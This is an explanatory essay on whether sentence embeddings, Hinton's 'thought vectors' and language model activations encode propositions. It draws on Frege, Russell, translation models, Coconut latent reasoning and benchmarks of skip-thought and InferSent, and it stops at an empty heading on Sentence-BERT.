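# Do neural vectors encode propositions? The evidence from sentence embeddings and from language model interpretability

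## What it would mean for a vector to encode a proposition

A neural network that reads a sentence turns it into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and then computes with them. In the mid-2010s Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural network research, proposed that one such vector could be a whole thought. Researchers have since built systems that turn any sentence into a vector, and tools for examining the vectors inside large language models. Experiments can partly settle whether any of these vectors encodes a proposition, meaning a content that can be true or false. The answer also depends on what propositions are and what counts as encoding one, and philosophers of language did much of the work on these questions long before such networks existed.

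### Propositions

An English speaker who says "Snow is white" and a French speaker who says "La neige est blanche" have said the same thing, which philosophers call a proposition. Crawford (2005), in *Propositions*, compares the two sentences to the numerals "4" and "IV", which look different but designate the same number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions*, a sentence is true or false only because it expresses a true or false proposition. Propositions are also what people believe, doubt and know. A German speaker and an English speaker who both think the earth is round share a belief, though they would express it in different sentences. The encyclopedia's general entry on propositions stipulates a definition based on these two roles, in truth and in belief, because the ordinary notion may be too jumbled to define consistently.

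The same sentence can also express different propositions. When two people say "I'm hungry", each expresses a proposition about a different person. An encoder that gave a string of words the same vector whoever spoke it would at best encode what the words mean in general.

A topic or a concept is not a proposition, because nobody can be right or wrong in thinking just "dogs". Gottlob Frege pointed out in *Begriffsschrift* (1879) that the idea "house" cannot become a judgement, while the circumstance that there are houses can. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers notes that if researchers find the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in an AI system, the system could be representing either *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*.

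Frege also separated a content from the act of judging it true. In his notation, a horizontal stroke introduces a content, and a small vertical stroke at its left end turns it into a judgement. Without the vertical stroke, the writer only puts the thought forward, perhaps to see what would follow from it. Judging, asserting, supposing and denying that grass is green are different attitudes to one content (Speaks 2005, *Frege's Begriffsschrift*). But Frege counted negation as part of the content. In an indirect proof, a mathematician may suppose that two line segments are *not* equal without judging that they are unequal, so the "not" must belong to what she supposes.

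Five sentences about one dog, one man and one occasion put these distinctions to work:

- The dog bit the man.
- The man was bitten by the dog.
- The man bit the dog.
- The dog did not bite the man.
- Someone was bitten.

"The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog" express the same proposition by Frege's criterion, which is that two judgements share their "conceptual content" if whatever follows from one, when combined with other premises, also follows from the other when combined with the same premises. His own example was the active and passive ways of saying that the Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea. He allowed that the two might differ slightly in meaning but thought the difference irrelevant to logic. "The man bit the dog" uses the same words as "The dog bit the man" but expresses a different proposition, and "The dog did not bite the man" contradicts it. "The dog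 bit the man" entails "Someone was bitten", but the reverse doesn't hold, because something other than the dog might have bitten someone.

### Three accounts of what propositions are

On one account a proposition is a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could have been. The proposition that the dog bit the man is the set of all worlds in which it did. Suppose, to keep things small, that there were only five such worlds. Each sentence then gets a list of five digits, with 1 for the worlds where it is true:

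| Sentence | Only the dog bit the man | Only the man bit the dog | Each bit the other | Only a cat bit the man | No bites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The man was bitten by the dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The man bit the dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The dog did not bite the man | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Someone was bitten | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

("Someone" covers people and not dogs.) Each row is already a vector. Negating a sentence flips every digit, and one sentence entails another if the second has a 1 wherever the first does. Yet no digit stands for the dog, the man or biting, and nobody could recover those parts from the row. If propositions are sets of worlds, a vector needs no internal structure to stand for one. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar account, in which the space of propositions resembles the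 collection of all sets of worlds, and compares what people and language models say by mapping both into that space. Chalmers finds the worlds account useful for a different reason. A mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings isn't built like a sentence, but a set of worlds can still specify what it gets right or wrong.

The table could not serve as a design for a real network, because even thirty independent yes-or-no facts make about a billion worlds. A usable vector would have to compress the list drastically. The account also has the well-known philosophical defect of treating all necessary truths as one proposition, since each is true in all worlds. In Crawford's example, anyone who believes that 5+5=10 would thereby believe that arithmetic is incomplete, which is a difficult theorem of twentieth-century logic.

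Most philosophers therefore prefer propositions with parts. Following Bertrand Russell, some take the parts to be the things and relations themselves, such as the dog, the man and the relation of biting, in a certain arrangement. The arrangement matters because, as the philosopher McGlone notes, the proposition that Socrates teaches Plato has exactly the same constituents as the proposition that Plato teaches Socrates. Russell worked for decades on the puzzle of what makes the parts a proposition rather than a list, but never solved it. Vectors raise a practical version of this puzzle, because something in the numbers must record whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog.

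On Frege's later view, propositions are made up of "senses" rather than things. A sense is a way of thinking of an object, and the same object can have several. Someone may believe that George Eliot was a novelist without believing that Mary Anne Evans was, although they were the same woman. The two claims express one proposition on Russell's view but two on Frege's. Frege's view may even distinguish propositions too finely. Crawford observes that a person could believe that lawyers are wealthy but doubt that attorneys are, which suggests two propositions where most people would see one meaning.

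The choice of account changes what an experiment shows. If an encoder gives "Lawyers are wealthy" and "Attorneys are wealthy" clearly different vectors, it is wrong on Russell's account but may not be on Frege's. If an encoder's vectors contain no information about who bit whom, but it still gets every inference right, it fails on both structured accounts and succeeds on the worlds account.

These accounts don't require anyone to find a set of worlds or an ordered list of objects inside a computer. Crawford thinks it best to treat the accounts as ways of representing propositions in a formal theory, since nothing could settle whether the proposition that Maggie is cooking is really the pair ⟨Maggie, cooking⟩ or the pair ⟨cooking, Maggie⟩. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends that people who study the insides of networks make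 a related distinction, between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The *vehicle* is the internal item that does the representing, such as a vector, and the *content* is what the item represents. A vector is never itself a proposition, but it may have one as its content.

### Vectors, embeddings and activations

A vector with two numbers is an arrow on a sheet of paper, and a vector with a thousand numbers is the same thing in a space nobody can draw. The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

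$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{|\mathbf{a}|\,|\mathbf{b}|}=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_nb_n}{\sqrt{a_1^2+\dots+a_n^2}\;\sqrt{b_1^2+\dots+b_n^2}}$$

The dot product in the numerator is large when both vectors have large values in the same places. Dividing by the two lengths keeps longer vectors from scoring higher just because of their length. For **a** = (3, 4) and **b** = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, each vector has length 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling **a** to (6, 8) leaves the cosine unchanged because the direction stays the same. Vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), have a cosine of 0, and vectors that point in opposite directions have a cosine of −1.

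An embedding is a vector that represents a piece of language, made by a procedure that places items with similar uses near each other. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) begins with counts of how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near a given word. Using those counts, "information" has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry". A program learns modern word embeddings from text. Each is typically a list of 50 to 1,000 numbers, and the individual numbers have no clear interpretation. A sentence embedding represents a whole sentence as a single list of fixed length.

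Large language models work somewhat differently. Their standard architecture, according to Jurafsky and Martin, is the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions in the text, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately, and both add their results to the vector already there. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token. The vector at any one layer and position is an activation. It lasts only while the model processes that text, whereas the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, stay the same across texts. Chalmers suggests that current thoughts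 would be in the activations, and standing beliefs, the kind a person keeps while asleep, in the weights.

A transformer therefore has a vector for every token at every layer, not a single vector for "The dog bit the man". In the largest models, each vector may contain ten thousand numbers or more. Models that generate text process it from left to right, so the activation at "dog" cannot reflect the words that come after it. One vector can hold the whole content only from "man" onwards, and even then the model may leave parts of it spread over several positions.

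### Six tests

The claim that a vector encodes "The dog bit the man" can mean at least six things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The least demanding standard is *recovery*, which requires only that someone can read the content back from the vector. A second network might reconstruct the sentence or a paraphrase, or researchers might train a probe (a small classifier or regression) to tell from the vector whether a dog did the biting. Even a list that replaces each letter of the sentence with a number meets this standard perfectly, as does any text file.

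The list of letters fails on *invariance*, which has two requirements. Sentences with the same content, such as "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog", should get nearly the same vector, and sentences with different contents should get distinguishable vectors. An encoder that sends every sentence to (1, 0) meets the first requirement but is useless because it fails the second. An encoder that just adds up fixed word vectors loses the word order, so it gives "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" the same vector. There is no principled threshold for "nearly the same", but a reasonable minimum is that the active and passive versions should be closer to each other than either is to the sentence with the roles swapped.

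An engineer could assign each proposition a random vector and keep a catalogue of the pairs. Paraphrases would share an entry, different propositions would have different entries, and anyone with the catalogue could look up the proposition for a given vector. But the vector for "The dog bit the man" would have nothing in common with the vector for "The dog bit the postman", and the catalogue would be no help with a sentence it does not list. To pass the test of *structure*, a vector must bind things to roles in a way that is consistent across sentences, so whatever marks the dog as the biter in one sentence should mark a dog, or a cat, as the biter in others. Williams and colleagues list as an open question whether and how language models build representations of whole propositions out of representations of objects and properties. Someone who holds the worlds account could accept a failure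 on this test without concern.

*Truth relations* are a separate test. Some fixed operation on the vectors should show that "The dog bit the man" entails "Someone was bitten", is not entailed by it, and contradicts "The dog did not bite the man". Recording the roles is not enough. A form with boxes for the biter, the bitten and "not" does that, but a reader still needs some logic to work out what follows from what. Cosine similarity alone is not enough either, because it is symmetric and entailment is not. In the table of worlds, "The dog bit the man" and "Someone was bitten" have a cosine of 0.82 in either order. The table's rows pass the test of truth relations with no role structure at all, so passing one test does not always require passing the one before it.

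An outside observer could establish everything so far without knowing whether the network uses the information. Chalmers explains that philosophers who ask what gives a mental state its content usually appeal to the information the state carries, to the system's use of it, or increasingly to both. Information alone is not enough. If a pattern of activity represented whatever causes it, then a pattern caused by dogs, and sometimes by foxes at dusk, would represent dogs-or-foxes-at-dusk and could never be mistaken. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) says that any theory of representation has to address this difficulty, known as the disjunction problem, and that a causal theory must also consider the representation's function in the larger system. This motivates the test of *use*, which requires later processing to depend on the content. Researchers can change the activations so that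 they encode "The man bit the dog", leave the text alone, and see whether the model's answer to who needs a bandage switches from the man to the dog. Vectors could stand in all the right logical relations and still fail this test, because later layers might ignore them.

A model can pass that test and still not take the content to be true. If "The dog bit the man" opens a short story, a competent model will later describe the man as limping, so the content affects what the model writes. It would do the same after "Suppose that the dog bit the man". The test of *attitude* is whether the model's state differs depending on whether it takes the content to be true. Passing it requires something in the activations that marks the content as judged true, as Frege's vertical stroke does. A model that wrongly accepts that the dog bit the man should still be in the accepting state. Other attitudes matter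 too. Chalmers points out that a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal, though the proposition could be the same in both. Williams and colleagues think that whether and how AI systems realise such differences internally is an important and under-investigated question.

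## The thought vector proposal and what it claimed

Hinton set out his proposal mostly in informal settings. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in November 2014, which KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* summarised, he said that AI researchers had traditionally made the mistake of expecting thoughts in the brain to look like expressions in Lisp, a programming language built from nested lists of symbols. People tell each other what they are thinking by producing words that would normally cause the same thought in a listener. Hinton argued that this doesn't make the thought itself a string of symbols in some unambiguous internal language. He pointed to new translation programs that had made a lot of progress by treating a thought as "a big state vector". These programs were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a list of numbers, the state, from each word to the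 next.

He expected this view to horrify traditional researchers, and he expected the idea that reasoning is just a sequence of such vectors to horrify them even more. So he asked critics to name in advance something that these networks would never learn to do, and to define it clearly enough to check whether they had learned it.

The phrase "thought vectors" appeared in The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015), where Hinton said, "I think you can capture a thought by a vector." According to the newspaper, each word has a position in a "meaning space", and a sentence is a path through those positions. A network condenses the path into one list of numbers, from which it can produce a French sentence. Hinton expected the approach to give computers common sense within a decade. In slides from around 2017, titled *Artificial Intelligence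 and the Vector Institute*, he wrote more bluntly that a thought is a big pattern of neural activity and "not anything like a symbolic expression".

The idea has roots in a 1986 network that learned family trees, which Hinton recalls in the *Geoffrey Hinton interview* on the teaching site DeepLearning.AI. Given a person and a relation such as "mother", the network had to name the relative. Psychologists then tended to think of a concept as a bundle of features, while AI researchers thought of it as a position in a web of relations to other concepts. The network turned facts that would normally go into such a web into a vector of features for each person, then used those features to infer further facts. The vectors he describes represent people, though, not propositions that could be true or false.

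On Reddit, Hinton credited the larger idea to the psychologist James McClelland, who had promoted it when computers were much too small to show its power. In 1990, Mark St. John and McClelland published a model that updated a single vector as it processed each phrase of a sentence, and they trained it to answer questions about who had done what. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) still cites their paper, along with some of the recent systems described below.

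Hinton's statements run together three claims that need different evidence:

- One vector can carry enough of a sentence for a network to translate it.
- Thoughts are vectors of this kind and not strings of symbols.
- Reasoning is a sequence of such vectors.

A translation program could succeed with a vector that only stored the words in compressed form, and its success would then be weak evidence about thoughts. Thoughts could also be patterns of activity even if no single vector represented a whole sentence.

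When Hinton says that thoughts are not strings of symbols, he is making a claim about their form. He denies that a thought has the form of a sentence, as the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that it must, but he doesn't deny that its content can be true or false. A road map has no subject or predicate, but it can be wrong about where a bridge is. Similarly, each row of digits in the table of possible worlds fixes when its sentence is true, though it contains no symbol for the dog or for biting. Hinton could therefore be right about the form of thoughts whether or not thought vectors encode propositions. His slides add that people refer to a thought by the words that cause it or that it causes, but this doesn't settle whether a thought can be true or false, since a headache also causes words and is neither.

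### A translator with one vector

The best evidence in 2014 came from Google. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, joined two recurrent networks. The first, the encoder, reads an English sentence *x*, and its final state is a vector *v*. The second, the decoder, starts from *v* and writes a French sentence one word at a time. The probability it gives to the French words *y*₁ to *y*ₙ is

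$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(y_t\mid v,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The English sentence appears on the right-hand side only through *v*, a vector of 8,000 numbers, so *v* must contain all the information the decoder has about the English. The training data contained about 300 million English words and their French translations. The encoder worked much better when it read the English backwards, probably because this put the first English words close to the first French ones.

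Sutskever and colleagues measured the results with BLEU, a standard score for translation that runs from 0 to 100. BLEU counts how many of the program's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in a human translation, and it penalises output that is too short. If the human translation is "The dog bit the man" and the program writes "The man bit the dog", all five words match, ignoring capitals, as do three of the four two-word runs, but none of the longer runs. These matches still count towards the BLEU score for a whole test set, even though the program's sentence reverses who bit whom.

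The system scored 34.8, against 33.3 for a conventional statistical system and 37.0 for the best system of the time. That score came from five networks working together, each with its own vector of 8,000 numbers. The best single network scored 30.6, so one vector held enough information for a usable translation, though a worse one than the conventional system produced.

Sutskever and colleagues also plotted the encoder's states for a few phrases in two dimensions. "I gave her a card in the garden" appeared near "She was given a card by me in the garden", and away from versions in which she gave the card. The researchers note that an encoder that ignored word order would have had trouble grouping the phrases this way.

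The plot shows the pattern that the invariance test requires. However, it is weak evidence because it covers only a handful of phrases, and a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information that 8,000 numbers can hold. Translation also doesn't require the vectors to capture truth relations or attitude. A translator must render a false sentence as faithfully as a true one and rarely needs to work out what follows from either.

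### Mooney's objection and the invention of attention

Raymond Mooney, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, had already objected to the whole approach when he opened a 2014 workshop on semantic parsing, the task of turning sentences into logical formulas. Hinton thinks that thoughts are not symbolic expressions of this kind. Mooney said that you can't cram the meaning of a whole sentence into a single vector, as his web page on the talk, *You can't cram the meaning of a whole %&!$# sentence*, records.

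A vector of 8,000 numbers has more than enough room for a sentence, so Mooney's complaint would be easy to answer if it were only about capacity. Picking out one 30-word sequence from a vocabulary of 160,000 words, the size Sutskever and colleagues used for English, takes about 520 bits, and 8,000 numbers at 32-bit precision hold 256,000 bits. The difficulty is that a network has to learn an encoding that works for new sentences and that a decoder can turn back into words.

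Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this packing was holding translation back. They kept one vector for each word of the source sentence, which also reflects the words around it. Before writing French word *i*, the decoder gives each source word *j* a score *e*ᵢⱼ for how relevant it is at that moment. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the word vectors *h*ⱼ:

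$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})},\qquad c_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j$$

This mechanism is called attention. The decoder computes a new average *c*ᵢ for each French word, so no single vector has to hold the whole sentence. To translate "the man", for instance, the decoder uses both words at once, because the French word for "the" depends on the noun that follows.

In otherwise similar networks, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8. Translation quality fell quickly as sentences got longer in the single-vector network, which lacked attention, but stayed steady even beyond 50 words in the network with attention. One test sentence was about a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The single-vector network translated the first part correctly but ended with a phrase meaning "based on his state of health", which kept the general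 subject but changed what the sentence claimed.

These results don't refute the claim that one vector can hold enough information for translation. After longer training, the attention network scored 28.5 on the same test set where Sutskever and colleagues' best single-vector network scored 30.6. The comparison isn't clean, because the single-vector network was larger and had a bigger vocabulary. Its size made up for much of what a single vector lacked. Cho likewise concludes in *Introduction to Neural Machine Translation with GPUs (part 3)* that a single vector needs a large model to handle long sentences. He compares the problem to zipping a file. A longer file normally gives a longer zip file, so it is odd to use a vector of the same length for every sentence.

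Most later language models adopted attention, but some researchers returned to the single vector and got very good results. Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual SONAR*, describe an encoder from Meta that turns a sentence in any of about 4,200 language varieties into one vector of fixed size. Translations decoded from these vectors beat those of NLLB-3B, a dedicated translation model, on several benchmarks. The encoder is a transformer and uses attention internally, but everything it passes to the decoder goes through one vector. This is what the translation claim requires, and the claim is now well supported for sentences of ordinary length. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* extends the same space to images and video, which is roughly what one would hope for if the vectors are "language independent", to use the phrase from Hinton's slides.

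### Reasoning as a sequence of vectors

Hinton described reasoning with vectors in two ways. On Reddit, he treated it as a sequence of a network's internal states. In a 2015 talk at the Royal Society, quoted in Datanami's *Can Thought Vectors Deliver Human-Level Reasoning?*, he suggested turning each sentence of a document into a vector and then modelling the sequence of vectors. Researchers at Meta published a version of each idea in December 2024.

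In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) built a version of the proposal that uses sentences. They split a text into sentences and used SONAR, the predecessor of Omnilingual SONAR, to turn each one into a vector, which they call a concept. Their model predicts the next vector from the previous ones without processing any words, and SONAR's decoder then turns the prediction into words.

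Predicting the next sentence was much harder than predicting the next token. A story can continue in many ways, and a model trained to minimise its average squared error will tend to predict the average of all the likely continuations, which may not correspond to any sentence. Stories from such a model scored 0.48 out of 1 on an automatic measure of coherence, against 0.98 for an ordinary language model of similar size. Diffusion, a technique from image generation, raised the score to between 0.94 and 0.97. It starts with random noise and removes it in steps, which lets the model produce one continuation instead of an average.

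Barrault and colleagues then trained a model with 7 billion parameters and compared it with ordinary models of about the same size. Its news summaries overlapped more with human-written ones than Llama-3.1-8B's did (23.7 against 20.4 on one dataset). But on an automatic measure of whether a summary captured the main ideas, it scored 0.28, against 0.66 for Llama. The researchers suspect that such measures are biased towards the style of ordinary language models, and the human summaries scored only 0.42. The model also did worse than Llama at expanding a summary into a longer text. It did best when tested across languages. Although trained only on English, it slightly outscored Llama on average over six languages that Llama officially supports, and it also did well in Vietnamese, Burmese and Hausa.

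Summarising and expanding texts require little deduction, so these results are better evidence about writing with sentence vectors than about reasoning with them. When the researchers added a little noise to a vector, the decoded sentence could lose much of its meaning, especially if it was long. The most fragile examples were typically web links, references, identifiers and numbers. This matters for propositions because a number often determines whether a sentence is true. A small error that turns 1937 into 1973 changes the proposition even though the topic stays the same.

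Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", is closer to what Hinton described on Reddit. Language models usually do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, a practice known as chain of thought. The model produces each word from its last vector and then reads the word back in. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) skip the word and feed the vector back in as the next input. They first train the model on solutions written out in words, then replace the first written step with vectors, then the first two, and so on.

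They tested this on GPT-2, a small model by current standards, using school math problems (GSM8k) and two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories (ProntoQA and ProsQA). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's staged training, with a fixed "pause" token in place of each vector | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
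| Coconut's staged training, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Coconut without the staged training | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

Most of Coconut's gain on ProsQA came from its staged training. It scored 97.0, almost 20 points above written steps, but a model that got the same training and a meaningless pause token instead of the vectors did nearly as well. On the mathematics problems the vectors did help, by 10 points over the pause tokens, though written steps were still better. When the model had no written solutions to learn from in stages, the vectors did not help. Coconut thus shows that a network can do some reasoning without putting it into words, but not that it can learn to do this without written examples.

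It is also unclear whether each vector is a thought with a single content. Hao and colleagues point out that their training pushes a vector to help predict the rest of the solution, not to store what the deleted step said. They argue that a vector can hold several possible next steps at once. In one puzzle, they made the model go back to words after one vector, and it gave its highest probability, 0.33, to the step that Alex is a "lempus". After two vectors it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which it could reach only through a different category, "grimpus". On this reading, the first vector encoded several candidate steps with different weights, and the model had not yet accepted any of them, including the proposition that Alex is a lempus. The evidence is indirect, since every language model spreads its probability over many next words before it picks one. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of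 Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a trade-off in picking a word, which commits the model to one path. This allows precise computation but makes an early mistake more damaging. That would help explain why written steps did better on the mathematics problems.

The successors of the Large Concept Model have moved back towards words. *SONAR-LLM* (2025) still reasons over sentence vectors but drops diffusion and learns from the words the decoder produces. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) trains a model to predict "concepts" as well as tokens, and in one comparison the extra layers raised average benchmark scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points. The largest system of this kind, described in the Intern-NCP Team's *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), has 8.9 billion parameters. It beat OLMo-3-7B, a somewhat smaller ordinary model trained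 on the same data, by 2.45 points on average and by 6 points on GSM8k.

A "concept" in that system is the average of the vectors for a fixed number of neighbouring tokens. If the number were four, the first concept in "The dog bit the man" could cover "The dog bit the", which doesn't express a complete proposition. So the gains are evidence that predicting more than one token ahead helps a model, but not that the model reasons in a sequence of whole thoughts.

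Hinton later made more modest claims about vectors. In 2021 he proposed GLOM, a design for networks that recognise how parts make up wholes. Downes, a blogger on technology and education, quotes its central idea as that similarities between big vectors explain how networks reason by analogy. In a later University of Edinburgh interview about the history of AI, Hinton listed among his main contributions the idea of representing words as vectors of neural activity, which he had promoted since the early 1980s. Neither idea requires a vector that encodes a proposition. A word on its own is usually not true or false, and to draw an analogy a network only has to register that two things are alike, without registering which of two claims follows from the other, as it must to draw a conclusion.

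## How sentence encoders are trained and what their similarity measures

An encoder's training determines which sentences get similar vectors, and those sentences may not say the same thing. By the invariance test, "The dog bit the man" should be closer to "The man was bitten by the dog" than to "The man bit the dog". Researchers have mostly trained encoders on proxies for sameness of content that are easier to collect, such as which sentences are adjacent in a book. They then compare the encoders' similarity scores with human ratings.

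### Skip-thought vectors

In *Skip-Thought Vectors*, Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015) trained a sentence encoder by predicting the sentences around each sentence. They adapted the idea from an earlier program that learned word vectors by predicting the words around each word.

One of their examples has three consecutive sentences: "I got back home", "I could see the cat on the steps" and "This was strange". A recurrent encoder, like the one in Sutskever and colleagues' translator, turns the middle sentence into a vector **h**. Two decoders then work from that vector. One tries to produce the sentence before and the other the sentence after. Training adjusts all three networks to increase the sum

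$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid \mathbf{h},\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})+\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(x_t\mid \mathbf{h},\,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the words of the next sentence and *x*₁ to *x*ₘ those of the previous one. If a decoder gives each word of "This was strange" a probability of 0.1, the sentence contributes 3 × ln 0.1 = −6.9. If the vector helps it raise each probability to 0.2, the contribution rises to −4.8. After training, only the encoder is of any further use.

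Kiros and colleagues trained two encoders on 74,004,228 sentences from 11,038 novels by unpublished authors. Each encoder produces a vector of 2,400 numbers. One processes the sentence forwards, and the other processes it in both directions and joins the two resulting vectors of 1,200 numbers each. Joining the outputs of both encoders gives a vector of 4,800 numbers, which did best in most of their experiments.

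Their first experiment used SICK, a collection of sentence pairs from descriptions of images and videos. Ten people rated how related the sentences in each pair were, from 1 to 5. For each pair, the researchers multiplied the two sentence vectors element by element and also took their absolute differences. They trained a linear classifier on these products and differences from 4,500 pairs to predict the rating. On the test pairs, the predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.858 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best earlier system, a Tree-LSTM, scored 0.868, but it used each sentence's grammatical structure and learned its vectors from SICK itself, while the skip-thought encoder was trained only on novels.

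But the objective depends only on what tends to come before and after a sentence, not on the claim the sentence expresses. If two sentences are likely to appear in the same contexts, the encoder can give them the same vector without increasing its training loss, even if one is true and the other false. Kiros and colleagues took a sentence in which Goodman says "I'll take care of it" and picks up the phonebook, and searched 500,000 sentences for the one whose vector was closest. They found one in which Julia says "I'll do that" as she comes in. Both sentences report an offer to help, and the same reply could follow either, but they are about different people and either could be true without the other.

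The objective can also separate sentences that express the same proposition. A novelist who writes "The man was bitten by the dog" will probably write about the man next, while one who writes "The dog bit the man" is a little more likely to write about the dog. An encoder that predicts well should therefore give the two sentences different vectors. Giving "The man bit the dog" its own vector would also help prediction somewhat, since the next sentence would often express surprise, but novels contain few such sentences to learn from. Skip-thought vectors did miss some swapped roles and some negations.

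### Entailment labels and weighted averages

The SICK result depends partly on the classifier, which learns from the ratings which of the 4,800 numbers to rely on. Plain cosine similarity is calculated without this learning step. *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (Conneau, Kiela and colleagues, 2017) compares both kinds of score for many encoders. Its plain cosine scores are for STS14, a set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity of meaning.

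| Encoder | SICK, with a trained classifier | STS14, plain cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-thought | 0.858 | 0.29 |
| Encoder of an English–French translation network | – | 0.43 |
| Average of standard word vectors (GloVe) | 0.800 | 0.54 |
| Weighted average of GloVe vectors | – | 0.69 |
| Recurrent network with random weights | 0.860 | 0.39 |
| Same network, trained on entailment labels | 0.885 | 0.68 |

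The translation encoder's low score is a reason to interpret the tests separately. A vector may hold enough information for a decoder to translate the sentence even if its cosine with other vectors is a poor guide to meaning.

The last row is InferSent, the encoder that Conneau and colleagues proposed. They trained it on 570,000 pairs of sentences that people had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. The encoder turns the two sentences into vectors **u** and **v**, and a classifier predicts the label from **u**, **v**, their element-by-element product and their absolute difference. Training adjusts both the encoder and the classifier to reduce errors. "The dog bit the man" entails "Someone was bitten" and contradicts "Nobody was bitten", so to do well the encoder has to preserve the difference between the last two sentences. This task is much closer to truth conditions than predicting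 the next line of a novel is. InferSent also trained in less than a day on one graphics processor, while the best version of skip-thought had taken a month.

The product and the difference are the same whichever sentence comes first, but **u** followed by **v** changes with the order. The classifier can therefore learn that "The dog bit the man" entails "Someone was bitten" and not the reverse. The cosine of **u** and **v** is the same in either order, so it cannot show which sentence entails the other. Conneau and colleagues suspect that InferSent's good cosine score comes partly from the product and difference, because these build a notion of distance into the training.

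The weighted average needs no training on sentences. Sanjeev Arora, Yingyu Liang and Tengyu Ma proposed it in 2017 as a simple baseline. It gives common words such as "the" less weight, averages the word vectors, and then removes the direction that the resulting sentence vectors have most in common. It scored 0.69 on STS14, against InferSent's 0.68. But like any average of fixed word vectors, it gives "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" the same vector. It matched the best encoders of its time on STS14 even though it fails the invariance test on every such pair, so an STS14 score is very weak evidence about whether vectors encode propositions.

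### Encoders with random weights

The recurrent network in the table with random weights had learned nothing about sentences, but it scored slightly higher than skip-thought on both measures. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, systematically studied such encoders, which combine existing word vectors using random weights. One encoder multiplies each word vector by a random matrix and pools the results, and another passes the word vectors through a recurrent network whose weights never change. They trained only the classifier for each task.

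"No Training Required" (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) concluded that modern sentence embeddings gained "surprisingly little" over random methods. Conneau and colleagues found similar results. Skip-thought did worse than a random recurrent network on four of seven standard classification tasks. InferSent did better than the random network on all seven, but never by more than 5 points.

Random weights work because the word vectors already contain most of what these tasks need. A random matrix mixes the numbers without destroying the information, and it can spread them over many more dimensions. Conneau and colleagues point out that more dimensions make it easier for a linear classifier to separate categories. Many of the tasks also depend largely on vocabulary, so a person could often do them from an alphabetical list of the words. They include judging whether a film review is positive, whether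 a sentence is subjective, and whether a question asks for a place or a number.

The Microsoft paraphrase corpus, one of the standard tasks, comes closer to the invariance test. A classifier has to tell whether two news sentences are paraphrases. Two thirds of the test pairs are (1,147 of 1,725), so always answering "yes" gives 66.5% accuracy. Averaged GloVe vectors reached 72.1%, Skip-thought 73.0% and the random recurrent network 73.2%. InferSent reached 76.2% when Conneau and colleagues trained it on more varied sentences, so its training added only about four points over averaging word vectors.

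The trained encoders may still have learned something about sentences. Skip-thought correctly classified 92.2% of questions by the kind of answer they ask for, against 85.8% for the random recurrent network. But when a network with random weights can do most of a task, the scores barely reflect whatever else an encoder has learned. So neither a high benchmark score nor a small lead over a random network was good evidence of whether an encoder represented whole thoughts.

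### Sentence-BERT and SimCSE

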